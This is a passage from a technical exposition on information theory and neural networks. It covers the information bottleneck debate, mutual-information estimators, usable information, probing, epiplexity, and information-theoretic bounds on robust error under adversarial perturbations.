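The entropy of a rounded T therefore grows without limit as the rounding becomes finer. Once X is known, T has a single value, so its entropy is zero at any precision. The mutual information is the difference between these two entropies, so it is infinite. If the narrowest layer so far has three neurons, each further binary digit of precision adds about 3 bits. Ordinary ReLU units can be an exception because they set every negative value to zero, which may collapse a whole region of inputs into one point.

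The theorem undermines I(X;T) as a measure of how much information a layer has discarded, but it does not prove that the layer keeps what matters for the label. I(Y;T) can never exceed H(Y), and it can be zero while I(X;T) is infinite. For example, a layer might copy one pixel with unlimited precision and drop the rest, when the label depends only on the dropped pixels.

With a finite dataset, I(X;T) is finite but almost as uninformative. For n distinct, equally likely inputs, it equals log n as long as no two inputs produce the same output. It changes only when a change in the weights merges or separates outputs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient-based training cannot optimize it.

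### The information bottleneck dispute

These results matter most for a theory of why networks work well on new data. In 1999 Tishby and two co-authors proposed the information bottleneck, which describes the best trade-off between forgetting the input and keeping information about the label. It looks for the representation that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(Y;T).

The number β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the label is worth. In the nine-copies example, three possible representations compare as follows.

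| The layer keeps | I(X;T), bits | I(Y;T), bits |
|---|---|---|
| All nine copies | 5.22 | 0.995 |
| The number of ones | 2.75 | 0.995 |
| The majority value | 1.00 | 0.990 |

The number of ones is better than the full list for every β, because it leaves out the order of the copies without losing any relevant information. The majority value is better than the number of ones unless β exceeds about 307.

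Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued in 2017 that ordinary training produces such representations without an explicit objective to do so. They trained small tanh networks on 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs and estimated each layer's information by sorting every neuron's output into 30 equal intervals. The layers gained information about the label in the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second phase, compression, to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. They believed that compression largely explains why deep networks do not overfit. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, however, compression also removed information about the label.

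Saxe et al. (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the compression with the original code and then changed the activation function. With ReLU units, the hidden layers' estimated information about the input only rose. They explained the difference using a single neuron that multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight. As the weight grows, the outputs of a tanh neuron first spread over many intervals and then pile up near −1 and 1, so the estimate rises and later falls to about 1 bit. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they keep spreading and the estimate keeps rising.

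Saxe and colleagues also rejected the other two claims. Training on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness, produced comparable compression. Some networks performed well on new data without compressing, while others compressed and performed badly. One of their experiments partly supports the theory. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about them, but this happened while the network was learning the useful inputs, not in a separate later phase.

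Goldfeld and colleagues then pointed out that the true I(X;T) in the original experiment could not have fallen. For almost all weights, a tanh network maps each of the 4,096 patterns to a different output, so the value stays at 12 bits, or 8.3 nats. When the researchers made the intervals smaller, the estimated curves approached that constant. The original estimates had measured how closely the outputs clustered.

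Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron so that they could study clustering through a quantity that changes during training, the information the neurons carry about the input. In their simplest case, one tanh neuron must separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. When the noise is low enough to distinguish all four outputs, they carry 2 bits about the input. As training continues, the first three outputs merge near one end of the tanh curve and only 0.81 bits remain. This is the entropy of the label, so the neuron still carries all the information about the label after losing 1.19 bits about the input.

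Their larger experiments showed that compression and accuracy do not always go together. A noisy version of the original tanh network compressed and reached 97% accuracy on test data, but its test loss began to rise after about 3,200 passes while two of its layers were still compressing. When a penalty on the weights kept the neurons away from the flat ends of the tanh curve, compression disappeared and accuracy was 98%.

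### How the estimates work and why they conflict

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews 20 studies that tracked estimates of mutual information during training. Six observed compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Much of the disagreement comes from the estimators, which measure different quantities that are all called mutual information.

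Binning divides each neuron's range into intervals and counts how many inputs fall into each combination of intervals. Geiger gives an example with 512 inputs in four equally common classes, each of which forms a cluster. For the same network, the estimate of I(X;T) depends on the choice of bins. If the bins are smaller than the gaps between points, the estimate is 9 bits, the logarithm of the number of inputs. If each cluster fits into its own bin, the estimate is 2 bits. If one bin contains nearly everything, the estimate is close to zero.

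Kernel estimators place a Gaussian bump of width σ around each output, which amounts to adding noise. If the n inputs produce the outputs t₁ to tₙ, one common formula gives an upper bound on the information left after the noise:

−(1/n) Σᵢ log [(1/n) Σⱼ exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / 2σ²)].

The value depends only on the distances between outputs relative to σ. It is log n when all the outputs are far apart and zero when they coincide. A related method computes an entropy from the matrix of pairwise similarities between outputs.

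Neural estimators train a second network to estimate mutual information. For I(Y;T), the network is a classifier that predicts Y from T, and subtracting its average loss from H(Y) gives a lower bound. For I(X;T), the network can be trained to reconstruct X from T. Another method, MINE, trains a network to score true pairs of X and T high and mismatched pairs low, and derives a lower bound from the scores. Such a bound can be low because the second network fails to pick up information that T contains, and Geiger notes that MINE performs poorly when the true value is infinite.

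None of these estimates has to obey the data processing inequality. Binned estimates can violate it because each layer computes from the previous layer's exact outputs, while the estimate uses rounded ones. For example, suppose two equally likely inputs produce outputs of 0.02 and 0.05, and the bins are 0.1 wide. Both outputs fall into the first bin, so the estimate is zero. If the next layer multiplies them by ten, they become 0.2 and 0.5 and fall into different bins, so the estimate rises to 1 bit. The true value is 1 bit at both layers, because the two outputs differ at each.

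Geiger found such violations in published work. Schiemer and Ye examined a network with two neurons in its third hidden layer and twelve in its fourth. The estimate of I(X;T) was higher for the fourth layer throughout training, because twelve neurons offer far more combinations of bins than two. A layer must also carry at least as much information about the input as about the label. The estimates violated this requirement in the final layer of a network that Wickstrøm and colleagues studied, and in the last layers of one that Jónsson and colleagues examined with a neural estimator.

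One published estimate of information conflicts with Fano's inequality. Fang and colleagues reported a network with 96.93% accuracy on handwritten digits, and a kernel estimate of about 1 bit for the last layer's information about the label. If the ten digits are equally common, 1 bit allows at most 58% accuracy, and 96.93% accuracy requires at least 3.03 bits. The estimate must therefore be wrong, and an upper bound on accuracy computed from it would be lower than the accuracy the network achieved.

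More data can reduce some of these errors, but in the noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues, the number of samples needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. Their theorem requires 4 billion samples to guarantee an error below about 0.8 nats in one of their small networks, though in practice they found that 4 million gave stable results.

### Making the quantity finite

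Defenders of the information bottleneck reasonably reply that one should measure information with noise or rounding included. In their 2017 paper, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby already described noise as crucial for making mutual information reflect how complicated a rule is.

Mild noise hardly changes what a network does. Goldfeld and colleagues' digit classifier made 50 errors on 10,000 images without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 86 at 0.2. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the internal representations also stay close to those of the noiseless network, so a noisy network is a reasonable substitute for it. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the classifier made about 2,200 errors. Noise this strong may destroy information the network needs, though it also makes training harder.

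Rounding can serve the same purpose if it is part of the network. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, built networks whose values all come from a limited set, so they could compute mutual information exactly. Every layer gained information about the label early in training, and the output layer later compressed in every experiment. Whether the hidden layers compressed depended on the activation function. Compression can therefore be real, but Saxe and colleagues' objection that it is not universal also holds without estimation error.

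Finite estimates of mutual information sometimes track accuracy as well. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusts the bins or the noise to each layer's values. Measured this way, some ReLU networks compress too, and Geiger reports that better performance on new data went with stronger compression in the final softmax layer. He attributes this to more confident networks producing fewer distinct patterns of output probabilities. In several studies, overfitting also appeared as a late fall in I(Y;T) on held-out data. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a later account sympathetic to the theory, accepts that the clustering of inputs from the same class drives compression in noisy networks.

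Even a finite value can miss properties that matter for classification. Amjad and Geiger describe two classes of points in a plane. One lies along a thin horizontal strip from 0 to 0.5, and the other along a thin vertical strip from 0.5 to 1. A network that adds the two coordinates and a network that reads only the vertical one receive the same score under the bottleneck objective, even after a threshold turns their outputs into labels. The first leaves almost no gap between the classes and the second leaves a gap of nearly 0.5, so the first is much more sensitive to small amounts of noise in the input. Amjad and Geiger attribute the successes of training methods based on the bottleneck, including better resistance to attacks, at least partly to the noise and approximations these methods introduce.

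Saxe and colleagues object that noise added only for measurement is arbitrary. Doubling every output of a linear layer and halving the next layer's weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but noise of a fixed size then blurs the layer half as much, so the layer's measured information rises. The finite value therefore depends on how precisely someone reads the layer. This makes it closer to usable information, the part that a reader with limited means can extract, than to the mutual information in the data processing inequality.

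## Why processing can raise accuracy without adding information

The bounds so far are for an ideal classifier, which has access to the exact probability of every label given every input and can compute with it. Real classifiers have to learn these probabilities from a limited number of examples, with limited computing power. A step that adds no information about the label, or even removes some, can therefore make a real classifier more accurate. For example, engineers routinely remove noise from photographs before classifying them, which would not make an ideal classifier more accurate.

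### Two Gaussian classes and a limited training set

Turgeman and Tirer analyse the effect of limited data using their two Gaussian classes, here in d dimensions with spread σ. They measure how well separated the classes are by

S = (distance between the centres / 2σ)².

The best possible rule assigns each input to the nearer centre. Its error, the Bayes error, is Q(√S), where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. If the centres are three standard deviations apart, S is 2.25 and the Bayes error is Q(1.5), or 6.7%.

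A real classifier has to estimate the centres from data. The one that Turgeman and Tirer study averages N labelled examples from each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. This classifier is strong for the problem because no unbiased estimate of the centres has a smaller variance than these averages, and its error approaches the Bayes error as N grows.

The decision depends on a sum of d terms, one per dimension, and such a sum is nearly normal when d is large. From its mean and variance, Turgeman and Tirer obtain

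error ≈ Q( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) ).

The 1 under the root represents the noise in the new input, which also affects the ideal rule. The other terms come from errors in the estimated centres. With S = 2.25, d = 2,000 and N = 100, the expression under the root is 1 + 4.45 + 0.02, or about 5.48. The error is then Q(0.64), or about 26%, almost four times the Bayes error.

For any k below d, a matrix can project every input from d to k dimensions while keeping the full distance between the centres, because it only has to preserve the direction that joins them. The same formula then applies with k in place of d. Projecting to 1,000 dimensions lowers the error to about 20%, and projecting to 100 lowers it to about 9%.

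The projection helps because it leaves fewer coordinates to estimate. If σ is 1, the squared error of each estimated centre averages d/N. Halving the number of dimensions reduces this from 20 to 10, while the squared distance between the true centres stays at 9. A random projection would keep only half of S on average, and halving S would raise the classification error to about 32.5%.

Choosing a good projection therefore takes knowledge of the classes. Turgeman and Tirer prove that unlabelled examples can supply it, because the pooled data vary most along the line that joins the class centres. The projection raises accuracy by using this knowledge of the distribution, which the classifier would otherwise lack. The projected input still contains no more information about its own label than the original did. A classifier that used the unlabelled examples directly could in principle do as well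 without a separate processing step.

### Why the gain vanishes with no data and with unlimited data

The formula gives the following errors for S = 2.25.

| Examples per class | Error in 2,000 dimensions | Error in 1,000 dimensions | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7% | 46.7% | 2% |
| 10 | 41.4% | 38.1% | 8% |
| 100 | 26.1% | 20.2% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 8.8% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 6.9% | 3% |

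With no training examples, the classifier performs at chance with or without the projection. With unlimited examples, it estimates the centres exactly and reaches the Bayes error of 6.7% either way, because the projection removes only noise. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the approximate error is lower after projection for every N between these extremes. They prove the same for training sets with classes of unequal size, under some conditions on S and N.

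The relative reduction in error peaks at about 25%, with some 250 examples per class. The peak is higher when the classes are better separated, because a larger share of the error then comes from poor estimates of the centres, which the projection improves. At S = 0.5625 the peak is only about 10%, because the Bayes error is already 22.7% and no processing can reduce that part. When data are plentiful, the reduction is larger for the less separated classes. In simulations with 10,000 examples in total, it was about 6% at the lower separation and 5% at the higher one.

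### Noisy photographs

Turgeman and Tirer then looked for the same pattern in deep networks. They added Gaussian noise to both the training and test images of CIFAR-10 to avoid a mismatch between them. They trained one ResNet18 on the noisy images and another on images that a separate network had first denoised. The denoiser was trained on 15,000 clean, unlabeled images that were not in the classifier's training set.

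A second experiment used Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of larger photographs. The processing step was an encoder, trained on the noisy images without their labels, that reduced each image from 224 by 224 pixels to 256 numbers. A small network then classified the 256 numbers, while a ResNet50 classified the noisy images directly.

| Images and noise level | Labelled images | Error without processing | Error with processing |
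|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 63.3% |
| | 5,000 | 60.4% | 49.8% |
| | 35,000 | 35.8% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4 | 1,000 | 74.5% | 64.8% |
| | 5,000 | 65.0% | 56.2% |
| | 35,000 | 45.4% | 43.2% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 50/255 | 5,000 | 80.0% | 48.7% |
| | 50,000 | 40.1% | 36.6% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 100/255 | 5,000 | 85.5% | 60.9% |
| | 50,000 | 50.0% | 48.2% |

Processing reduced error in every case, and far more when labels were scarce. As the theory predicts, the largest relative reduction was greater at the lower noise level, at 18% on CIFAR-10 compared with 14% at the higher level.

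The clean images gave the denoiser an advantage over the classifier, but Turgeman and Tirer obtained similar results with a denoiser trained only on noisy images. The Mini-ImageNet comparison is harder to interpret because the two systems also differ in architecture. The encoder is a vision transformer, so some of the 31-point gap at 5,000 labels may come from a better network or training method rather than from the processing itself.

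### Usable information

Limited computing power has a similar effect, even when data are unlimited. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of prediction rules that a reader is able to use. Each rule f turns an input x into probabilities for the labels. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the lowest average log loss that any rule in the family achieves:

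H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for rules that see no input, and usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Xu and colleagues also require that the family V let the reader ignore the input, so extra input never hurts. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. For linear regression with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to R², the share of variance explained.

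An encrypted label shows how processing can increase usable information. Let Y be a fair bit and K a random key bit. The input consists of K and an encrypted bit C, which equals Y if K is 0 and the opposite of Y if K is 1. K and C together determine Y, so the mutual information between the input and Y is 1 bit. Suppose the classifier can only turn a weighted sum of K and C into a probability. Neither bit alone reveals anything about Y, and the best such classifier always gives Y = 1 a probability of 50%, so the usable information is zero.

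A hidden layer with two ReLU neurons can compute K − C and C − K and replace negative results with zero. The two outputs add up to Y, so the same kind of reader now extracts the full bit. The layer even loses half a bit of information about the input, because its outputs are the same for K = C = 0 and K = C = 1.

Xu and colleagues make the same argument about messages encrypted with RSA, a standard method whose public key everyone knows. Anyone with unlimited computation could recover the original text, so the encrypted and original messages have the same mutual information with any label, but a practical language model can use only the original.

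This does not overturn the data processing inequality. As long as the reader's family includes the rule that always reports the true class frequencies,

I_V(T→Y) ≤ I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;X).

Processing can bring usable information closer to the ceiling but never above it. Fano's inequality limits the accuracy of every predictor, whereas usable information can guarantee the accuracy of the best rule in a particular class of predictors. When that rule's top choice is wrong, it gave the true label a probability of at most one half, so its log loss is at least 1 bit. H_V(Y|X) is the rule's average log loss, so if it is 0.1 bits, the rule errs at most 10% of the time.

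The measure is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, for families that are not too complex, the estimation error typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples.

Usable information has its own weaknesses. Log loss and accuracy can diverge. In the encrypted example, a linear threshold gets three of the four combinations of K and C right even though the usable information is zero. Usable information also describes the best rule in the family, which may not be the rule in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems with the same 1 bit of usable information, one always right and the other wrong half the time.

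### Why later layers are often easier to read

To measure what a linear classifier can extract from a layer, researchers often train one, called a probe, on the layer's output while leaving the network unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) does this for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Probe error fell from 99% at the input to 88% after three blocks of layers, 51% after thirteen and 31% after the sixteenth and last. The data processing inequality rules out any gain in information from layer to layer, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use.

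The figure for the input exaggerates the contrast because Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by averaging each channel over the whole image. The probe at the input therefore received only three numbers, one for each colour channel, while the probe at the end received 2,048. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six successive blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so the number of channels cannot explain the whole trend.

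Training favours layers that make the classes linearly separable, because the network's last step is a linear classifier and cannot succeed otherwise. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) describes how a layer can help by moving the class averages apart or by pulling the examples of each class closer to their average. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) reports that separation in trained classifiers tends to improve by a roughly constant factor per layer, and offers a theory of this for networks without nonlinear functions.

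Even untrained layers can raise a probe's accuracy. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Most of the improvement came from the first ReLU. As in the encrypted example, a nonlinear function can expose combinations of inputs that a linear probe cannot compute by itself.

Later layers are not always more useful than earlier ones. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) found that on harder images such as CIFAR-10, the first layers may leave class separation unchanged or temporarily worsen it. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), probes of language models on a retrieval task typically did best at intermediate layers. *Superior Molecular Representations from Intermediate Encoder Layers* (2025) describes a broader study in which intermediate layers outperformed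 the last one by up to 16% across 32 tasks.

Part of the reason is that the last layer is fitted to the training objective, which may differ from the task a probe is trained for. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) cites networks trained to colour black-and-white images, whose middle layers are the most useful for classification. Accuracy also depends on the type of probe. With kernel methods, which can draw curved boundaries between classes, *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) found that intermediate layers tended to give higher accuracy than the last layer, even on CIFAR-10 classification.

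### Readers with few examples

In the Gaussian problem, the projection raises accuracy only because it lets the classifier find a good rule from fewer examples. Usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, stays the same for a linear classifier because the best linear rule in 2,000 dimensions is already the ideal one.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) make this objection in general form and propose a measure that depends on the data seen so far. Their reader starts with prior beliefs, updates them on N examples and then predicts. Bayesian mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing the input improves the reader's predictions, measured under the true distribution. As N grows, it approaches usable information, or ordinary mutual information if the reader's prior includes the true distribution.

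With few examples, the value can be negative. Suppose X and Y are independent fair bits, but the reader initially believes that they match with probability 2/3. Seeing X then has an average value of −0.085 bits, because the reader would have predicted Y better by staying at 50%. Processing can increase the value, while extra features can reduce it. Pimentel and Cotterell found in tests on grammatical labels that the language model BERT's high-dimensional representations did worse than a much simpler one when examples were very scarce, because the probes overfitted.

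This also answers a puzzle about probing that Pimentel and others raised in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). BERT's representation of a sentence cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself, but it can let a probe learn grammatical labels from far fewer examples.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that the result of a comparison at one dataset size depends mostly on that size. They prefer to fix a target loss and measure how hard it is to reach. In the Gaussian problem with S = 2.25, for example, reaching 10% error takes about 1,200 examples per class in 2,000 dimensions and about 600 after projection to 1,000 dimensions.

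### Epiplexity

The measures above all concern a chosen label. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can learn from a dataset as a whole. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets within a fixed time limit, and look for the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(data)].

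The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, which measures structure that the learner can discover, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. Coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, and a repeating pattern such as 010101 has little of either.

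Computation alone can increase both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string. The string's Shannon entropy is at most the length of the seed, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to its full length for any reader without enough computing power to break the generator. The string's epiplexity stays almost constant because such a reader finds nothing in it to learn.

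Computation can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues studied cellular automata, rows of binary cells in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They applied a fixed rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the result from the starting row. The starting row determines the result, so an ideal reader would have no uncertainty. The models learned rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computation, which indicates high epiplexity.

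The order of the data also affects what a model learns. Chess records that listed the final position before the moves were harder for models to predict than records of the same games with the moves first, but models learned more structure from them. Both versions contain the same total information under Shannon's theory.

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. Their simpler method, which they acknowledge is not rigorous, sums the amount by which the loss at each training step exceeds the final loss. A stricter method encodes how one network learns from another's outputs, but it is typically two to ten times slower. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

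The theory is also less developed than the examples suggest. Assuming certain cryptographic functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This bound grows much more slowly than the epiplexity they see in some natural data.

*Compositional Objectives* (2026) objects that epiplexity is hard to use in training because neither estimation method provides a low-compute signal that gradient descent could optimise batch by batch. According to *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026), epiplexity describes the structure available in principle but leaves out the resources needed to learn it in a finite time.

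Epiplexity has a more basic limitation for accuracy on a particular task. As Finzi and colleagues state, it counts all the structure a model can learn, whether or not that structure is relevant to the task. A network may therefore learn a great deal from a dataset with high epiplexity without getting better at predicting Y.

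## What a perturbation the network cannot see does to the information

After an adversary adds δ to the input, the network computes everything from X̃ = X + δ. The data processing inequality limits every layer to I(Y;X̃) bits about the label, instead of I(Y;X). The perturbed input may carry less information about the label than the original, the same amount, or more, depending on how the adversary chose δ.

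### Three meanings of "unseen"

People call a perturbation unseen when the network receives X̃ but not δ separately, when a hidden layer gives the same output for X̃ as for X, or when a person notices no difference between the two images.

None of these implies the others. A sticker on a road sign is obvious to any driver, but a network receives only the picture of the sign with the sticker on it. People don't notice the perturbation in an ordinary adversarial example, but it changes the network's answer, so at least the last layer must respond to it.

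A change that people overlook can also carry information about the label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) perturbed training images slightly so that a standard network assigned each one to a new class, then relabelled the images with that class. The new labels look wrong to people, but a network trained on these images classified ordinary test images well, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the new classes in ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that training on seemingly mislabelled images works, but adds that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns and only exploit blind spots in one network's weights.

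### The cost of hiding δ

A network that received δ along with X̃ could subtract it and recover X exactly, so it would lose nothing. Since (X̃, δ) and (X, δ) determine each other, they carry the same information about Y. The chain rule splits it in two ways:

I(Y;X̃,δ) = I(Y;X̃) + I(Y;δ|X̃)

I(Y;X,δ) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;δ|X)

Equating the two lines gives the exact loss:

I(Y;X) − I(Y;X̃) = I(Y;δ|X̃) − I(Y;δ|X).

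The last term cannot be negative, so hiding δ loses at most I(Y;δ|X̃) bits of information about the label. This is how much δ would add for someone who already has X̃. If the adversary chose δ using X alone, the last term is zero and the loss is exactly I(Y;δ|X̃).

When δ can take only finitely many values, the loss also cannot exceed H(δ|X̃), the uncertainty about δ that remains once X̃ is known. For example, an adversary who adds the same pattern to every image removes no information, because anyone who knows the pattern can subtract it. The pattern may still ruin the accuracy of a classifier trained without it.

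Real attacks often leave traces that reveal part of δ. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks on a classifier also disturb a second network, trained on clean images, without class labels, to match crops of the same picture. The paper's defence searches for a small correction to the image that restores the second network's normal behaviour, then classifies the corrected image. It improved on earlier defences by more than 7.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3 points on ImageNet.

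Mao and colleagues explain the gain with Fano's inequality. They treat the correct answers to the matching task as extra information S, and prove that the upper bound on accuracy rises if I(Y;S|X̃) is positive. But the defender cuts the crops from X̃ and so knows which ones match. S therefore adds no information about Y beyond what X̃ already provides, and the condition fails. A better explanation is that the second network supplies knowledge of what clean images look like, which makes the information already in X̃ easier to use.

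### What the adversary knows

Suppose the adversary chooses δ from X, perhaps with some random draws, but knows nothing more about the label. The variables then form a longer chain,

Y → X → X̃ → T → Ŷ,

and the data processing inequality gives I(Y;X̃) ≤ I(Y;X). Many standard attacks do not fit this chain. The fast gradient sign method increases the loss for the true label, so whoever runs it must know Y. The label then influences X̃ directly as well as through X, and the inequality no longer applies.

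A perturbation can lower a classifier's accuracy while increasing the information its input carries about the label. Suppose the label Y is a fair bit, and the classifier outputs its input unchanged, a noisy copy of Y that is correct 90% of the time. The copy carries 0.531 bits about Y. An adversary who knows Y and may flip the copy can always set it to the opposite of Y. The classifier is then always wrong, but the perturbed copy carries a full bit about Y. Someone who knew about the attack could reverse the copy and always be right, which was impossible before the attack.

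Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found this effect by accident in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* and named it "label leaking". They trained a network on ImageNet images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of images perturbed at a budget of 8/255. The attack makes a simple change that depends on the true label, and they believe the network learned to recognise this change.

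The effect vanished when Kurakin and colleagues used an attack that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. A network trained and tested on that attack scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on perturbed ones. The effect also vanished with multi-step attacks, whose changes are harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label in the attack with the network's prediction. The network computes that prediction from X, so this also restores the chain.

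With more classes, an adversary can make every class look like the next one. Suppose each input contains the correct name of its class, one of ten equally common classes. The name carries 3.32 bits of information about the class. If the adversary replaces each name with the next on the list, a classifier that reads the name has zero accuracy, but all 3.32 bits remain because a reader who knows the rule can undo the replacement. If the adversary instead writes a name at random, the same classifier is right 10% of the time, but no information about the class remains.

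Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) tried a version of this on real images in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They assigned each class a fixed target class and perturbed the training images towards it, with a budget of 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images with their original labels classified 7.25% of clean images correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing and 94.56% after training on clean images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 1.45%.

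Fowl and colleagues also relabelled each perturbed image with the wrong class predicted by the network used to craft it. Networks trained on the relabelled images did substantially better on clean ones, so the perturbed images still contained a strong signal, but it was associated with other labels. When the target classes are a fixed permutation of the true ones, that signal also identifies the true class.

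I(Y;X̃) limits the accuracy of the best classifier that knows how the adversary behaves. A classifier built for unperturbed inputs can do much worse, so its low accuracy under attack is not evidence that information about the label has disappeared.

### Fixed rules and random choices

In the nine-copies example, suppose an adversary who knows Y can flip two copies after the noise. The majority vote then fails whenever the noise flips three or more, which raises its error from 0.09% to 5.3%.

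An adversary who sees only the nine copies can do almost as well by reversing the majority whenever two flips are enough. The error is then 5.2%, slightly lower because the adversary occasionally corrects a majority that noise had already made wrong.

Yet this second attack removes no information about Y. It turns three ones into five, four into six, five into three and six into four, and leaves all other inputs unchanged. Anyone who knows this mapping can recover the original number of ones, which is a sufficient statistic for Y, and err only 0.09% of the time. The same decoding would err 5.2% of the time if the adversary stopped attacking. A robust classifier has to do well with and without the attack, because it must settle on one decision rule before the adversary acts.

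An adversary can remove information only by giving the same perturbed input to cases with different labels, which usually takes some randomness. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) makes this point about agents that learn by trial and error how an environment responds to their actions. The adversary interferes during training, so the agent learns about a false environment. If a fixed rule turns the true environment into the false one, an agent that knows the rule may be able to recover the true environment.

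In their example, one side thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has a strong air defence, and sends drones to find out. If the defender always displayed the opposite of the truth, an opponent who knew this could work out the answer. Choosing what to display by a fair coin toss reveals nothing, even to an opponent who knows about the coin.

Lu and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the agent's average loss that holds whatever the agent does. They assume that each possible environment has its own best policy, and that any other policy loses at least a fixed amount of reward. The average loss is then at least that amount multiplied by the error rate of the best guess about the true environment, and Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on this error rate. In the drone example, the best guess is wrong half the time, so the agent loses at least half the fixed amount on average.

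Such an attack can be simple to carry out. Without knowing how the environment works, the adversary can relabel its states with a random permutation and keep the same permutation throughout training.

### A floor under every classifier's error

A classifier's robust error is one minus its robust accuracy. Testing with a single allowed attack can only underestimate it, and no classifier makes fewer errors on the perturbed data than the best possible one. For every classifier and every allowed attack,

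robust error ≥ error on X̃ ≥ Bayes error of X̃.

The Bayes error on data from any one allowed attack is therefore a lower bound on every classifier's robust error. This holds even if the adversary knows Y, and it does not require the Markov chain Y → X → X̃. Fano's inequality, with I(Y;X̃) in place of I(Y;X), gives a weaker lower bound on robust error.

The error floor is useful only when the attack makes inputs with different labels hard for any classifier to tell apart, rather than just fooling one network. If the attack makes each class look like the next, the Bayes error on the perturbed data may be zero, and the floor then gives no information about robustness.

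In the nine-copies example, such an attack is possible with two flips. If Y is 0 and noise has produced three or more ones, the adversary changes the input to have exactly five ones. Two flips are not enough if there are eight or nine ones, but this almost never happens. If Y is 1 and the input has seven ones, the adversary changes it to have five ones in about 31% of cases. Inputs with five ones are then equally likely under both labels. Applying the same rule with 0 and 1 swapped, in both the label and the input, makes inputs with four ones equally likely under both labels too.

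After the attack, 10.6% of inputs have four or five ones and carry no information about Y. The best guess is wrong for half of them, so no classifier can have a robust error below 5.3%. The majority vote achieves this error, so it is the best possible defence against two flips. Similar attacks give the lower bounds for other numbers of flips.

| Flips allowed | Majority vote's error | Floor for any classifier |
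|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 61.3% | 50% |

With four flips, the adversary can give the perturbed inputs the same distribution under both labels, so they carry no information about the label and no classifier can do better than guessing. An attack with two flips leaves 0.894 of the original 0.995 bits. Fano's inequality then gives a lower bound of only 1.4% on the error rate, because the missing information is concentrated in a tenth of the inputs.

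*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) describes the problem as a zero-sum game between a learner who picks a classifier and an adversary who picks the perturbations. According to the paper, Pydi and Jog proved in 2021 that, for two classes, the best lower bound of this kind equals the optimal robust error.

### The attack that minimises mutual information

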